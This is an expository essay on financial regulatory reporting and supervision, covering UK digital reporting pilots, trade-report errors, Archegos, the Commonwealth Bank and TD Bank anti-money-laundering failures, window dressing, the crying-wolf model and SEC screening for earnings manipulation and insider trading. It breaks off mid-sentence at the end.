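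The idea came out of hackathons in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 the two authorities and six large financial firms spent six months building a prototype. It covered mortgage reports and the calculation of a bank's main capital ratio, and it ran on a shared ledger, according to the Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1* (2019). The firms would label their data using a common standard, and the regulators wrote the reporting instructions in a programming language. The prototype simulated sending these instructions to the firms and running them there.

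If a rule asked for the total value of mortgages larger than 4.5 times the borrower's income, the regulator, under the prototype's approach, would publish a short program to calculate it. The program would pick out the loans labelled as mortgages and add up those larger than 4.5 times the figure labelled as income. A bank would no longer need to interpret the rule, but it would still need to decide which figure in its old systems to label as income, and whether to include last year's bonus.

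The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*, published in January 2020, covers a second pilot with seven banks, which tested whether the approach was worth the money. Large lenders were spending an average of £1.15 million a year on staff for mortgage reporting, of which £700,000 went on responding to new rules and requests. About 40% of the total went on producing the reports, 30% on gathering and preparing the data, and only 15% on interpreting the rules. The project team still listed inconsistent interpretation among the biggest causes of cost, perhaps because mistakes at that stage create work later. Firms also said that preparing data was expensive partly because old systems held the same data in several places, which code can't do much to fix.

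The team concluded that the approach was unlikely to pay for itself if it covered only mortgages. It expected the benefits to come sooner if the approach also covered two more types of report, ideally added while the rules were changing anyway. No existing product met all the team's requirements.

Accounting data was harder to handle because some definitions could not be coded unambiguously and staff often adjust the totals by hand, which no central program can reproduce. Provisions also depend on judgement, so the approach would have been least useful to a bank examiner for accounting data.

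After the pilots, the authorities did not require banks to run official code. They commissioned an independent review of the pilots from PA Consulting, and the FCA's *Digital regulatory reporting* page describes a third phase. They also set up a joint programme with the industry, Transforming Data Collection. The Bank of England has since moved its banking work into a new project, Future Banking Data (Bank of England, *Transforming data collection*). In February 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published a discussion paper on the project, *Future banking data*.

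Most of the visible results so far are reports that firms no longer have to send:

- The FCA removed three returns early in 2025, which helped 16,000 firms. It then went further, with changes that it said would help 36,000. In June 2025 it had consulted on dropping two more returns, collecting another less often, and no longer making firms file a form to say that they had no staff discipline to report.
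- The PRA proposed deleting a set of bank reporting templates from 1 January 2026 and estimated that this would save the industry about £26 million a year, according to Retail Banker International.
- In May 2026 the FCA added a return, an annual one for larger retail banks that replaces unpredictable one-off requests (A&O Shearman's *UK FCA new annual regulatory return to replace ad hoc collection* (2026)). It asks for 30% fewer data points than the request of 2024, as TLT's *FCA formalises annual retail banking data reporting* notes.

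A supervisor loses nothing by dropping a form that nobody reads, and firms may take more care over the remaining ones. But the cuts don't make the remaining reports more accurate, and Britain has had serious trouble with accuracy.

### Ten years of faulty trade reports

In March 2019 the FCA fined UBS and Goldman Sachs International for errors in the reports they must send after trading shares, bonds and similar products. The FCA uses these reports to look for insider dealing and market manipulation. UBS paid £27.6 million for errors in 135.8 million reports between November 2007 and May 2017. Goldman Sachs International paid £34.3 million for errors in 220.2 million reports between November 2007 and March 2017. In 2017 the FCA had fined Merrill Lynch International £34.5 million for failing to report 68.5 million trades in exchange-traded derivatives over two years.

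The EU's reporting regime for these trades began in November 2007, so both UBS and Goldman Sachs had been making errors since the start. The periods cover many separate faults, some of which will have been shorter than others, but errors got through for more than nine years at firms with ample resources to check. About 49 million of the UBS reports concerned trades that it did not have to report. Most of the rest were incomplete or inaccurate.

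The FCA blamed ordinary failings at both banks. They changed their systems without enough control over the effect on their reports, and they didn't keep their reference data in good order. Goldman Sachs also didn't test properly whether its reports were accurate and complete. Someone comparing a few hundred reports with the original trades every month would have had a good chance of finding the larger faults.

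The fines come to between 16 and 20 pence per faulty report for UBS and Goldman Sachs, and about 50 pence for Merrill Lynch. We can't tell how many cases of market abuse the FCA missed because of the errors. An analyst who searched for a suspicious trade and found nothing would have had no reason to think the trade was missing.

### When two firms report the same trade

Under the EU's derivatives rules, both sides of a trade normally report it, a safeguard that the British share-trading reports lacked. In 2025 the system took in 13.8 billion reports of new trades, changes and terminations from 184,000 firms and other reporting parties, according to ESMA. Software compares the two sides' reports, and ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR REFIT* (2025) defines the tests, such as a count of open trades that only one side has reported when both should have.

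Around 30% of derivatives reports were unpaired in mid-2024, just after the new format came in. ESMA reports that this had fallen to between 10% and 12% by the end of 2025. Pairing means only that the repository has found both reports of a trade, and ESMA's annual report does not give the rate at which the details of paired derivatives reports agree. An older freedom of information request by the trade publication Risk.net found that only 40% of reported swaps matched properly (*Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*), but that figure is not comparable with the new pairing figures.

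ESMA publishes figures on how often the two sides' reports match for repos and similar deals, in which firms borrow cash or securities against collateral. Through 2024 and 2025 its tests flagged between 50% and 64% of records because details of the loan didn't match, and around 65% or more because details of the collateral didn't. These deals change often, and the two sides may update their records at different times, so many of the mismatches are probably harmless. A supervisor who wants to know who holds which collateral in a crisis would still have to separate the harmless mismatches from the rest.

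Some faults are visible in a single report. In late 2025 about 10% of open derivatives had no valuation, down from more than 25% earlier in the year. Without a valuation, a supervisor can't see whether a firm is making or losing money on a trade.

Part of the improvement came from people following up. National authorities contacted 86 firms about 228 reporting problems that ESMA's tests had found, and a year later 149 of those problems had shrunk by at least half. ESMA largely credits the follow-up, but it has no comparison group. Data quality was rising across the whole market as firms got used to the new format, so some of these problems would probably have shrunk anyway.

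Penalties can't explain much of the improvement. In 2024 EU authorities imposed two sanctions or similar measures for breaches of the derivatives reporting rules, with fines totalling €90,000. They imposed none over the kind of trade reports that UBS and Goldman Sachs were fined for.

Checking one report against another is expensive because firms have to investigate every mismatch and send corrections. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (July 2026) identifies this as one of the three main costs of reporting. ESMA estimates that firms spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on three overlapping sets of transaction reports, and it wants to merge them so that firms report each trade once.

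ESMA rejected the simplest saving, requiring only one side to report, because authorities would lose an independent record to check against. But it also recommends that a bank should always report for both sides when its customer is a non-financial company, and that repositories should stop comparing reports when one firm reports for both sides. Nobody at the repository could then discover the €5 million mistake in the earlier example.

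This may be a reasonable tradeoff. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of the firms that have to report but account for less than 10% of reported trades. The bank would be legally liable for the accuracy of the report, and the two firms would still have to compare their records to manage their own risks. They might find a mistake, but they would find it before the supervisor did, and the supervisor might never hear of it.

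### Archegos

In March 2021 Archegos, an American family office (a firm that invests one family's wealth), collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion, of which Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. Archegos had bet heavily on a few shares, mostly through total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client any rise in a share's price and the client pays the bank any fall. The bank usually buys the shares itself to cover its side.

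The client deposits only part of the position's value, so it can take a position much larger than its own money would otherwise allow. With a 20% deposit, €100 million is enough for a €500 million position. Credit Suisse's average deposit on its swaps with Archegos fell to 7.5% in 2019, which would allow a position more than 13 times the deposit. At that level, if the shares fell by 10%, the client would owe more than it had deposited.

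American regulators could see little of this. Family offices didn't have to file the reports that hedge funds file, and US rules on reporting this kind of swap took effect only in November 2021. Each bank knew its own trades with Archegos but not what the others had lent. But European banks had to report their swaps under EMIR, including swaps with American clients.

ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) examined those reports. The value of the shares underlying Archegos's swaps with banks in the EU and its close neighbours rose by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. Five shares made up 80% of its bets on rising prices. A week before the default, the swaps in these reports alone covered more than 3% of the shares available to trade in one of those five companies. ESMA concluded that there were warning signs two months before the collapse.

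The danger was at least partly visible in the data. But most of Archegos's reported trades had been with British banks, which stopped reporting to the EU system at the end of 2020 because of Brexit. Anyone tracking only the reported total would have seen it fall sharply just as the real risk was growing.

The study does not describe any alert or enquiry before the default. Its analysts knew in 2022 which name to search for and which months to look at. To find the client in early 2021, an authority would have needed a program that ranked every client by how fast its positions were growing and how few shares they were in. It would also have flagged new funds building their first positions, and ESMA didn't test how many false positives it would have produced. Because such collapses are rare, the base-rate problem applies here too.

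It is also unclear who would have acted. Archegos was American, its biggest lender was Swiss, and confidentiality rules kept the combined figures from the banks, which could have asked for larger deposits. Risk officers told Risk.net that they doubted supervisors' data would prevent a repeat (*Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time*). Authorities have since used the data more actively, and national regulators looked at it almost daily during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023. But they already knew about that crisis, and it is harder to find one unknown firm in a calm market.

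### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

Nobody seems to have used the Archegos reports in time. At Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, the reports did not exist, and the gap took almost three years to come out.

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank introduced machines that credited cash deposits to accounts immediately. Customers could deposit up to A$20,000 at a time anonymously, according to Fox Business' *Commonwealth Bank Blames Coding Error for Alleged Breaches of Money-Laundering Law*. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC within ten business days. The machines were supposed to generate these reports automatically. After an unrelated software update in late 2012, a coding error stopped most of them from doing so.

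From November 2012 to September 2015 the bank failed to file 53,506 reports on time, about 95% of the reportable transactions through the machines, according to FST's *CBA responds to AUSTRAC probe, blames coding error for alleged money laundering*. AUSTRAC still received the other 5%, and presumably the bank's reports on cash paid in at its branches, so the data never stopped completely. The machines had been in use for only about six months when the fault began, so there was little history to make a sudden drop stand out.

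The bank could have found the fault much more easily by counting the cash deposits of A$10,000 or more in its own ledger each month and comparing the total with the number of reports it had sent. A check like this can detect an error even if nobody knows its cause.

The bank said that the error became apparent in 2015, and that it told AUSTRAC within a month, sent the missing reports and fixed the code. But AUSTRAC alleged in court papers that the bank took two years to fix the problem completely after first discovering it, according to iTnews' *CBA allegedly took two years to fully fix its IDM software error*.

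AUSTRAC sued Commonwealth Bank in August 2017. In June 2018 the bank agreed to pay A$700 million, which AUSTRAC said would be the largest civil penalty in Australian history, and the Federal Court approved it that month. The bank had set aside only A$375 million. ZDNet's *Commonwealth Bank and Austrac reach AU$700m agreement over anti-money laundering breaches* reports that the bank admitted 53,750 breaches. Nearly all of them were the late cash reports, but the penalty was not for those reports alone. The bank also admitted that it had not properly assessed the risks of the machines on 14 occasions (Commonwealth Bank, 2018), and the case included failures to monitor accounts and to report suspicious activity on time.

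Before the settlement, the bank suggested that the 53,000 or so missing reports might count as a single breach, since one error had caused them all (iTnews' *CBA blames coding error for alleged money laundering*). This argument suited the bank, but it does describe how automated reporting fails. Software that has been set up wrongly repeats the same mistake until somebody notices, whereas clerks filling in forms by hand would forget some of them here and there. A handful of faults also spoiled millions of entries in the British trade reports. Automation probably reduces the number of human mistakes, but the mistakes that remain can be very large.

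### Smaller on the last day of the quarter

A report can also mislead when every figure in it is correct, because many rules measure a bank on a single date that it knows in advance, such as the last day of the quarter.

The leverage ratio, for example, divides a bank's capital by the total size of its business, and the international minimum is 3%. Suppose a bank has €30 billion of capital and normally has €1,050 billion of assets, which gives a ratio of 2.9%. In the last days of the quarter, it doesn't renew €100 billion of short-term loans as they come due, so on the reporting date it has €950 billion of assets and a ratio of 3.2%. A few days later it lends the money again. Economists call this window dressing.

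Banks can do this most easily with repos, which often last only a day. In a 2015 working paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Benjamin Munyan used confidential data on a large American repo market and found that banks from outside the United States withdrew about $170 billion, roughly a tenth of the market, at the end of each quarter. This fits the rules, under which many foreign banks calculated their leverage ratio from figures on the last day of the quarter, while American banks had to use averages.

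The world's largest banks face a similar incentive once a year. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, scores each of them on how much damage its failure would do. Scores are grouped into bands 100 points wide, and banks in higher bands must hold more capital. A bank that lowers its score from 235 to 225 drops a band, which cuts its surcharge from 1.5% to 1% of its risk-adjusted assets. If those assets are €500 billion, it needs €2.5 billion less capital. Economists at the European Central Bank found that these banks cut back several activities at the end of the year, and that those with the most to gain cut back more.

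Validation rules can't detect this. An examiner who visited in February and read the files for 31 December would also find them in order. Only someone who compared the reporting date with the days on either side would see the dip.

The Basel Committee said in 2018 that window dressing to meet the leverage ratio was unacceptable. In 2019 it decided that banks should also publish a version of the ratio that uses daily averages for repos and similar deals. In 2024 it proposed using averages over the year for most of the data behind the scores of the largest banks. The Bank of England had already made Britain's biggest banks average their leverage ratios.

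Averaging means more work, because a bank has to produce reliable figures for every day instead of four days a year. But it removes most of the benefit of shrinking briefly. A bank that sheds €100 billion for three days in a 90-day quarter lowers its average by only about €3 billion. To lower it by the full €100 billion, the bank would have to stay smaller all quarter, which is what the rule was meant to achieve.

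## Automated alerts for money laundering

To fight money laundering, authorities ask banks to watch their customers and report anything suspicious. Unlike reporting a leverage ratio, which only requires a bank to measure itself, this requires somebody to decide what counts as suspicious. Banks process too many payments for staff to read, so they leave the first decision to software.

### Who checks what

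Europe and the United States each divide anti-money-laundering work among three layers, as dalla Pellegrina et al. describe. Banks and other firms monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to a financial intelligence unit, a state agency that analyses them. Cases that its analysis supports go to the courts. The American unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

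American banks file two main kinds of report. They must report any cash transaction above $10,000, a fixed rule much like the one Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines failed to apply. Since 1996 they have also had to file suspicious activity reports, which require judgement. These cover transactions of $5,000 or more that the bank suspects involve illegal money, are designed to evade the reporting rules, or make no sense for that customer. The authorities deliberately left "suspicious" vague, because people who know a fixed rule can avoid it.

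Suppose a florist usually deposits $8,000 in cash a month and one month deposits $60,000. The bank's software has rules, called scenarios, that describe patterns worth investigating. One of them compares a business's deposits with its past deposits, and it raises an alert. An investigator at the bank reads the account history and perhaps calls the branch. If the florist has just sold a delivery van, the investigator closes the alert. If nothing explains the money, the investigator files a report with FinCEN, normally within 30 days, and FinCEN makes it available to the police and other agencies.

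The supervisor is outside this chain and checks whether the bank's own checks work. Examiners from the OCC, for example, assess whether a national bank's programme has adequate controls, a responsible officer, trained staff, independent testing and enough information about its customers. If a payment never reaches the software, examiners have no alert to review and no badly closed case to find.

### What TD Bank's software didn't see

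In October 2024, TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion and the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to money-laundering and reporting offences. According to the Justice Department's announcement, also published by the IRS as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank's automated system did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024.

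According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), this happened because the software recognised payments by their transaction codes, and many payments had no code it could use. It lacked the codes for 98% of domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries wages and household bills. It also missed about half of funds transfers and nearly all cheques and similar instruments. TD admitted only the facts in its guilty plea and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

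The scenarios were out of date as well. TD had installed the system in 2008 with the vendor's ready-made scenarios, without considering whether they suited its business. The Justice Department found that the bank added no new ones from at least 2014 until late 2022, while FinCEN describes a dozen additions between 2013 and 2015. The two accounts differ on when the freeze began, but in both it lasted for years. Staff proposed six new scenarios between 2017 and 2021, and the bank implemented none. It had stopped making changes during a software upgrade that lasted until the end of 2019, and then largely stopped again while it replaced the software. In 2011, managers "paused" a scenario for large cash deposits by businesses, and it stayed off for at least ten years.

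When TD extended coverage to something new, it didn't always check whether the scenarios could work. It began offering the payment service Zelle in 2017 and monitored it with scenarios built for much larger transfers. The thresholds were so high relative to Zelle's limits that the bank expected only a handful of alerts a month. In 2021, managers called new scenarios "regrettable spend" unless the bank absolutely needed them.

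### Who noticed

Many people noticed that the software was missing things. The consent order gives these examples, among others:

| Year | Who raised it | What they found | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Anti-money-laundering staff | Almost no monitoring of domestic ACH payments | A senior manager rejected their proposed scenario |
| 2017 | An internal coverage assessment | The same gap | Later assessments wrongly reported that the system covered ACH |
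| 2018 | Internal audit | Scenarios left out some countries that TD itself rated high-risk | Managers approved only changes that would not add false positives |
| 2020 | Internal audit | Half of the scenarios' mandatory reviews were still outstanding after three years | A senior manager agreed that TD needed new scenarios but cited the budget |
| 2023 | An outside consultant | The replacement system would raise far more alerts, partly because it covered more payments | Executives saw at least four presentations and added no interim controls |

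The false coverage assessments lasted for years because nobody tested which payments were reaching the software. This is close to compliance theater, work that satisfies a check without reducing the risk the check is meant to address. The Justice Department also found that parts of the programme looked adequate on paper.

TD's federal regulators repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring over the decade. But FinCEN's account suggests that they learned the full size of the gap late, and that the bank began to address it only after one of them had found out. When a regulator asked about Zelle, TD named the scenarios it used but didn't give their thresholds. Comparing the value of all the payments TD had processed with the value that had passed through its software would have exposed the gap, as a similar comparison would have at Commonwealth Bank.

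People also caught individual cases that the software missed. In 2021 an employee's written referral, rather than an alert, led an analyst to accounts with signs of human trafficking. The bank then wasted some of this information when a manager told branch staff to stop sending referrals about certain customers for six months because an investigation was already open. Some staff took this to mean that the activity was fine. Software could also find activity that people had missed. In April 2024 a recently added scenario that looked for changes in customers' behaviour led TD to report an account about four years after the suspicious activity began, although the bank's checks on that customer had found nothing to worry about.

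### Fitting the alerts to the staff

TD's reluctance to fix the gaps makes more sense given how many people it would have needed to read the alerts. In 2018 the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. Adding every high-risk country to its cash-machine scenarios would have increased the monthly alerts from those scenarios by more than 250%, so staff suggested adding the countries and changing another setting to bring the number back down. In 2023 the bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the alerts from the replacement system.

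So the staff budget determined how much the software looked for. This is the reverse of what people usually hope for from automation, and it follows from the base rate. When most alerts are false, wider coverage mostly adds work. Early on, TD added to the problem by adjusting its scenarios mainly to cut false positives, which it could count, with little attention to the suspicious payments it had missed. Reviewers of the system told TD in 2017 to look for both.

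FinCEN found that the backlogs also caused TD to file more than 6,000 suspicious activity reports late. These reports covered over $500 million. In all, TD failed to report about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions properly or on time.

The Justice Department imposed $1.89 billion on TD through a fine and a forfeiture, and FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion, its largest penalty ever. Together, these exceeded the American bank's 2023 profit of about $2.3 billion. The OCC and the Federal Reserve imposed $450 million and $123.5 million, but ABA Banking Journal (2024) notes that these count towards the other two amounts, so the total is well below the sum of all four. TD also had to accept outside monitors for three years under one agreement and four under the other.

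### How many alerts become useful reports

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, collected 2017 figures from 19 institutions for a larger survey, *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up enquiry from law enforcement.

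If those rates held everywhere, 1,000 alerts would produce 40 reports and one or two enquiries. But the survey came from a group that wants lighter reporting rules, and enquiries to the bank are a poor measure of how much investigators use the reports, because they can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank. An old report may also matter only when the same name turns up years later. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 financial year, too many for people to study one at a time.

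Reports can also be useful in bulk, because together they can reveal patterns that nobody at a single bank could see. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a FinCEN analysis that linked 33,904 reports to suspected digital-asset investment scams worth about $12.7 billion.

In *From (Possible) Detection to Action*, Nazzari and Aziani (2025) found that about 88% of new criminal proceedings prompted by reports of suspected money laundering in Italy concerned other offences, such as fraud, loansharking and tax evasion. Whether that is a failure depends on the system's purpose. A report that uncovers a loan shark is useful, but it is weak evidence that banks can recognise laundering. Nazzari and Aziani also found signs that the reports may be getting less accurate as their number grows.

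### Crying wolf

More reports can mean less information. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, set out why in a formal model of one bank, one government and one payment, which may or may not be money laundering. It works like this:

1. The bank pays to monitor the payment and gets an imperfect signal, high or low, of whether it is laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report. The report is too short to convey everything the bank knows, so the government can't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one.
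3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government finds laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent payment.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of the fine. Suppose that one payment in 100 is laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. The chance that a payment is laundering is then about 8% after a high signal and about 0.1% after a low one. Suppose also that filing a report costs the bank $50 and that the government discovers 5% of the laundering that banks don't report.

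With a fine of $500,000, not reporting a payment after a high signal has an expected cost of about $2,080, so the bank files a report. After a low signal the expected cost is $28, less than the $50 cost of filing, so it doesn't. About 8% of the payments it reports are laundering. If the fine rises to $1 million, the expected cost of not reporting after a low signal is $56, so the bank reports every payment. Only 1% of the reported payments are then laundering, the same share the government would find by picking payments at random.

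The government could cause the same problem without changing the fine. If it doubled its investigations and discovered 10% of unreported laundering, a fine of $500,000 would be enough to make the bank report everything. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful and the government investigates more. On this argument, raising fines after the Patriot Act of 2001 was an intuitive mistake. Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, since every weak report makes the others less informative and the bank currently bears none of that loss.

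There was suggestive evidence that this had happened. Fines and reports had risen in the United States while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen, and estimates of the amount laundered had stayed flat. But prosecutions might have fallen because prosecutors had other priorities. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found more reports and worse information in most of the countries it compared, with the Netherlands as an exception. It attributed the difference to Dutch authorities teaching banks how to comply, while American authorities relied on harsh sanctions.

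TD Bank is an awkward case for Takáts's model. Takáts recommends lower fines because banks are honest informants rather than criminals, but TD pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, and FinCEN had already penalised it in 2013 for failing to file suspicious activity reports. The model does allow for a bank that monitors too little, since fines must be large enough to make monitoring worthwhile. TD's eventual penalty was enormous, but for more than a decade the bank may have thought a penalty unlikely. Making detection more likely would have helped more than increasing the fine. In the model, either change pushes a bank towards reporting everything, but an examiner who compares totals can find a gap in monitoring without penalising any single missed report.

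### What inspections did to reporting in Italy

In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) tested whether pressure from supervisors leads banks to report transactions that aren't suspicious. The Bank of Italy, where they worked, and the financial intelligence unit inspected 325 of 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. If inspectors found a suspicious transaction that a bank hadn't reported, they asked the bank to explain and could propose a penalty.

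Gara and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare reporting in the quarters just before and after an inspection, giving more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones. Inspected banks filed about 3.6 more reports a quarter, an 18% increase over the average bank's 20.

The financial intelligence unit scores every report for risk, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgement, and it had rated about half of all the banks' reports as high-risk. The extra reports included about 1.7 high-risk and 1.6 low-risk ones per quarter, so the increase didn't lower the share rated high-risk. Under the crying-wolf argument, that share would have fallen if the pressure had been too strong. The pressure may have been weaker than in the United States.

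The banks' own scores changed more. After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they marked as high-risk but only 7% more that they marked as low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that either the banks had invested in better checks and believed their new reports were more serious, or they wanted to look more diligent. The intelligence unit saw no clear improvement in the mix of reports, which I think slightly favours the second explanation.

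Nearly all of the effect came from the 192 inspections that ended in some action, from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine. Banks that faced action filed about four more reports a quarter than other inspected banks, while the effect of an inspection without any action was too small to distinguish from zero. This resembles the Brazilian finding that banks responded most when the supervisor had caught them breaking a rule.

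Supervisors didn't choose banks at random, and the banks they acted against probably had the most room to improve. Gara and colleagues could adjust for size, region, earlier reporting and an index of past compliance that inspectors hadn't seen, but not for tip-offs supervisors may have received. The main estimate also doesn't show how long the extra reporting lasted.

### Would better software help?

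Machine learning could reduce the number of false alerts or find patterns that fixed scenarios miss. Project Hertha, an experiment that the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England reported in 2025, tested this on artificial payment data. Individual banks see only their own customers, so the project added a model that used data from across a whole payment system. Banks that used the model's output as well as their own monitoring found 12% more illicit accounts, and the improvement was 26% for patterns that were new to them.

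Those gains are useful but modest, and they come from artificial data, where the researchers know which accounts were used for laundering. A real bank doesn't know that, so it usually has to train a model on its own past reports. A model trained on TD's reports would have learned little about the kinds of payment that TD never monitored, and its data would have been missing the same transaction codes.

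### The American reform

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed what it called a fundamental reform of the rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. The other banking agencies published matching proposals. The Federal Reserve was the last to do so, in July. Banks would have to assess their risks, take account of the government's published priorities and put more resources into riskier customers and activities. Supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures and give less attention to isolated or technical ones. FinCEN would also get a larger role in supervising the programmes.

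Treasury officials argue that the present system too often measures success by the volume of policies and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). When FinCEN asked for views on reform in 2020, firms complained that examiners' expectations were unclear or inconsistent, which made it hard to decide where to put their staff. A bank that fears criticism over any unfiled report has a reason to file too many, so supervisors could reduce over-reporting by overlooking small errors, without cutting fines for serious failures. FinCEN has kept imposing such fines, including one of $125 million on UBS's American brokerage arm in August 2026, its largest penalty against a broker.

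Haque (2026) reports in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* that there is disagreement over whether the change would make supervision smarter or weaker. The consultancy K2 Integrity calls the proposal a small but meaningful step whose success depends on consistent supervision and clearer standards of effectiveness. Without such standards, neither a bank nor an examiner can easily show that a programme is working, and both may go back to counting reports.

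TD Bank's failure was plainly systemic, so the proposed rules would still have covered it, but it is less clear that anyone would have found it. An omission in a list of countries, or a scenario left off after a software upgrade, looks technical until somebody adds up the payments it affects. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* explains that the proposal would also tell independent auditors not to replace a bank's risk-based design decisions with their own judgement. TD told its regulator that it hadn't monitored domestic ACH payments because it had historically rated them low-risk. That sounds like a design decision, but the bank couldn't find any analysis behind it.

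## Screening company accounts and investors' trades at the SEC

A bank's investigators can study only that bank's customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, receives the accounts of every listed company and can search many years of trading records, so its staff can look for patterns that nobody would notice in the files of a single company or trader.

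### The missing fours

American companies report their earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares, and usually round it to a whole cent. Investors compare this figure with stock analysts' forecasts, and falling a cent short can lower the share price.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares and earns $23.44 million in a quarter. That is 23.44 cents a share, which it reports as 23 cents. If its accountants can add $60,000 to profit, earnings reach 23.50 cents a share and the company can report 24. The addition is about a quarter of 1% of its profit, and slightly lowering the estimate of the bonuses it will pay might be enough. A company with the same number of shares that earned 23.14 cents a share would need $360,000. The adjustment needed to round up is smallest when the first digit after the decimal point is a 4.

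If companies never adjusted their earnings this way, that digit would be a 4 in about a tenth of reports. *Quadrophobia* (Grundfest and Malenko, 2009) found that 4 appears less often than that, and named the pattern after a fear of fours. The paper analysed the filings of 22,460 companies from 1980 to 2006, according to The Stanford Daily. A later version covered 951,612 quarterly reports from 25,189 companies up to 2013, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer.

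An examiner reading one company's books would probably not notice the pattern. A $60,000 change to an estimate is small enough for an accountant to defend, and an honest company has a 28% chance of going three years of quarterly reports without a 4. Even over ten years the chance is about 1.5%, so among 5,000 honest companies we would expect about 74 to have no fours. The full sample, by contrast, should contain about 95,000 fours, and chance would rarely produce a shortfall of even 1%. The pattern is therefore strong evidence about companies as a group but weak evidence about any one of them.

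The published version, *Quadrophobia* (2022), found that a company's history of missing fours predicted later corrections to its accounts, SEC enforcement actions and shareholder lawsuits. The pattern was stronger when executives' pay depended more on the share price and when the company expected to break the terms of its loans. It was especially strong when rounding up let the company meet analysts' forecasts.

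But Grundfest and Malenko accept that proper accounting could produce the pattern. For example, a company that earned 23.44 cents may look harder for legitimate corrections than one that earned 23.54.

### The earnings-per-share initiative

The SEC's enforcement division runs its own screen, the EPS Initiative, for companies that manipulate their earnings. The SEC (2020) announced the initiative's first two cases in September 2020 but did not explain how the screen works or whether it counts fours.

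One case concerned Interface, a carpet manufacturer in Georgia. In several quarters of 2015 and 2016, its accounting staff made manual adjustments that they could not support, often when internal forecasts suggested that the company would miss analysts' estimates. Some of these changed the amount set aside for managers' bonuses. The company agreed to pay $5 million. Its former chief accounting officer agreed to pay $45,000 and to stop practising as an accountant before the SEC for at least three years. Its former chief financial officer agreed to pay $70,000 and to stop for at least one year.

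The other case was against Fulton Financial, a Pennsylvania bank. In late 2016 and early 2017, when Fulton was on track to meet or beat earnings forecasts, it understated its earnings by recording an allowance against its mortgage servicing rights, the rights to earn fees for collecting mortgage payments. The allowance didn't follow the method that Fulton described in the same filings. In mid-2017 Fulton reversed it, which added a cent to earnings per share in a quarter when the bank would otherwise have missed the forecast. Fulton agreed to pay $1.5 million. Neither company admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

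The filed accounts alone could not have proved either case. Investigators needed Interface's internal forecasts and the details of its adjustments, and they had to compare Fulton's allowance with its stated method. The SEC didn't say how many companies it had flagged and then cleared, so we can't tell how often the screen flags a company wrongly.

### People who keep trading at the right time

The SEC also searches trading records for insider dealing, or trading on important information that the public doesn't have. The law firm Brooks Pierce explains that these cases traditionally started with whistleblowers, banks' suspicious activity reports, or referrals from stock exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA. Investigators might begin with a merger and look at who had bought shares just before the announcement, though many of those buyers would have had ordinary reasons.

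The SEC's Analysis and Detection Center, part of a unit formed in 2010, looks for insider dealing by starting with the traders. Fortune (2016) describes its staff searching 15 years of trading data, billions of rows in all, for people who repeatedly made well-timed trades ahead of corporate news. By late 2016 this method had led to nine insider-dealing cases, about 7% of those the SEC had filed since 2014, according to the Taipei Times (2016). The SEC can now also use the Consolidated Audit Trail, a much larger record of orders in American markets.

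In Fei Yan's case, for example, the SEC's data analysis flagged one of Yan's trades as suspicious. The SEC alleged that Yan had searched the internet for "how sec detect unusual trade" before making it (Arnold & Porter, 2019). Yan had also read about earlier insider-dealing cases and used a brokerage account in another name. The SEC's staff looked at profitable trades in several deals, found that one law firm had advised on all of them, and traced the trades to Yan, whose wife worked at the firm. The SEC didn't charge her.

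Disguising the account hid the trader's name but not the pattern of trades. Yan could have hidden that pattern only by making fewer or less profitable trades.

Good timing alone does not prove insider trading. If a million people each bought shares 20 times a year, and one purchase in 100 happened to come just before good news, about 43 of them would make four or more well-timed purchases in a year by luck. Investigators must also show that a trader had inside information and that somebody broke a duty by using it or passing it on.

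In July 2022 the SEC (2022) filed three cases that had begun at the center, against nine people who had allegedly made more than $6.8 million between them. Each complaint described how the information had reached the traders and what the person who supplied it got in return:

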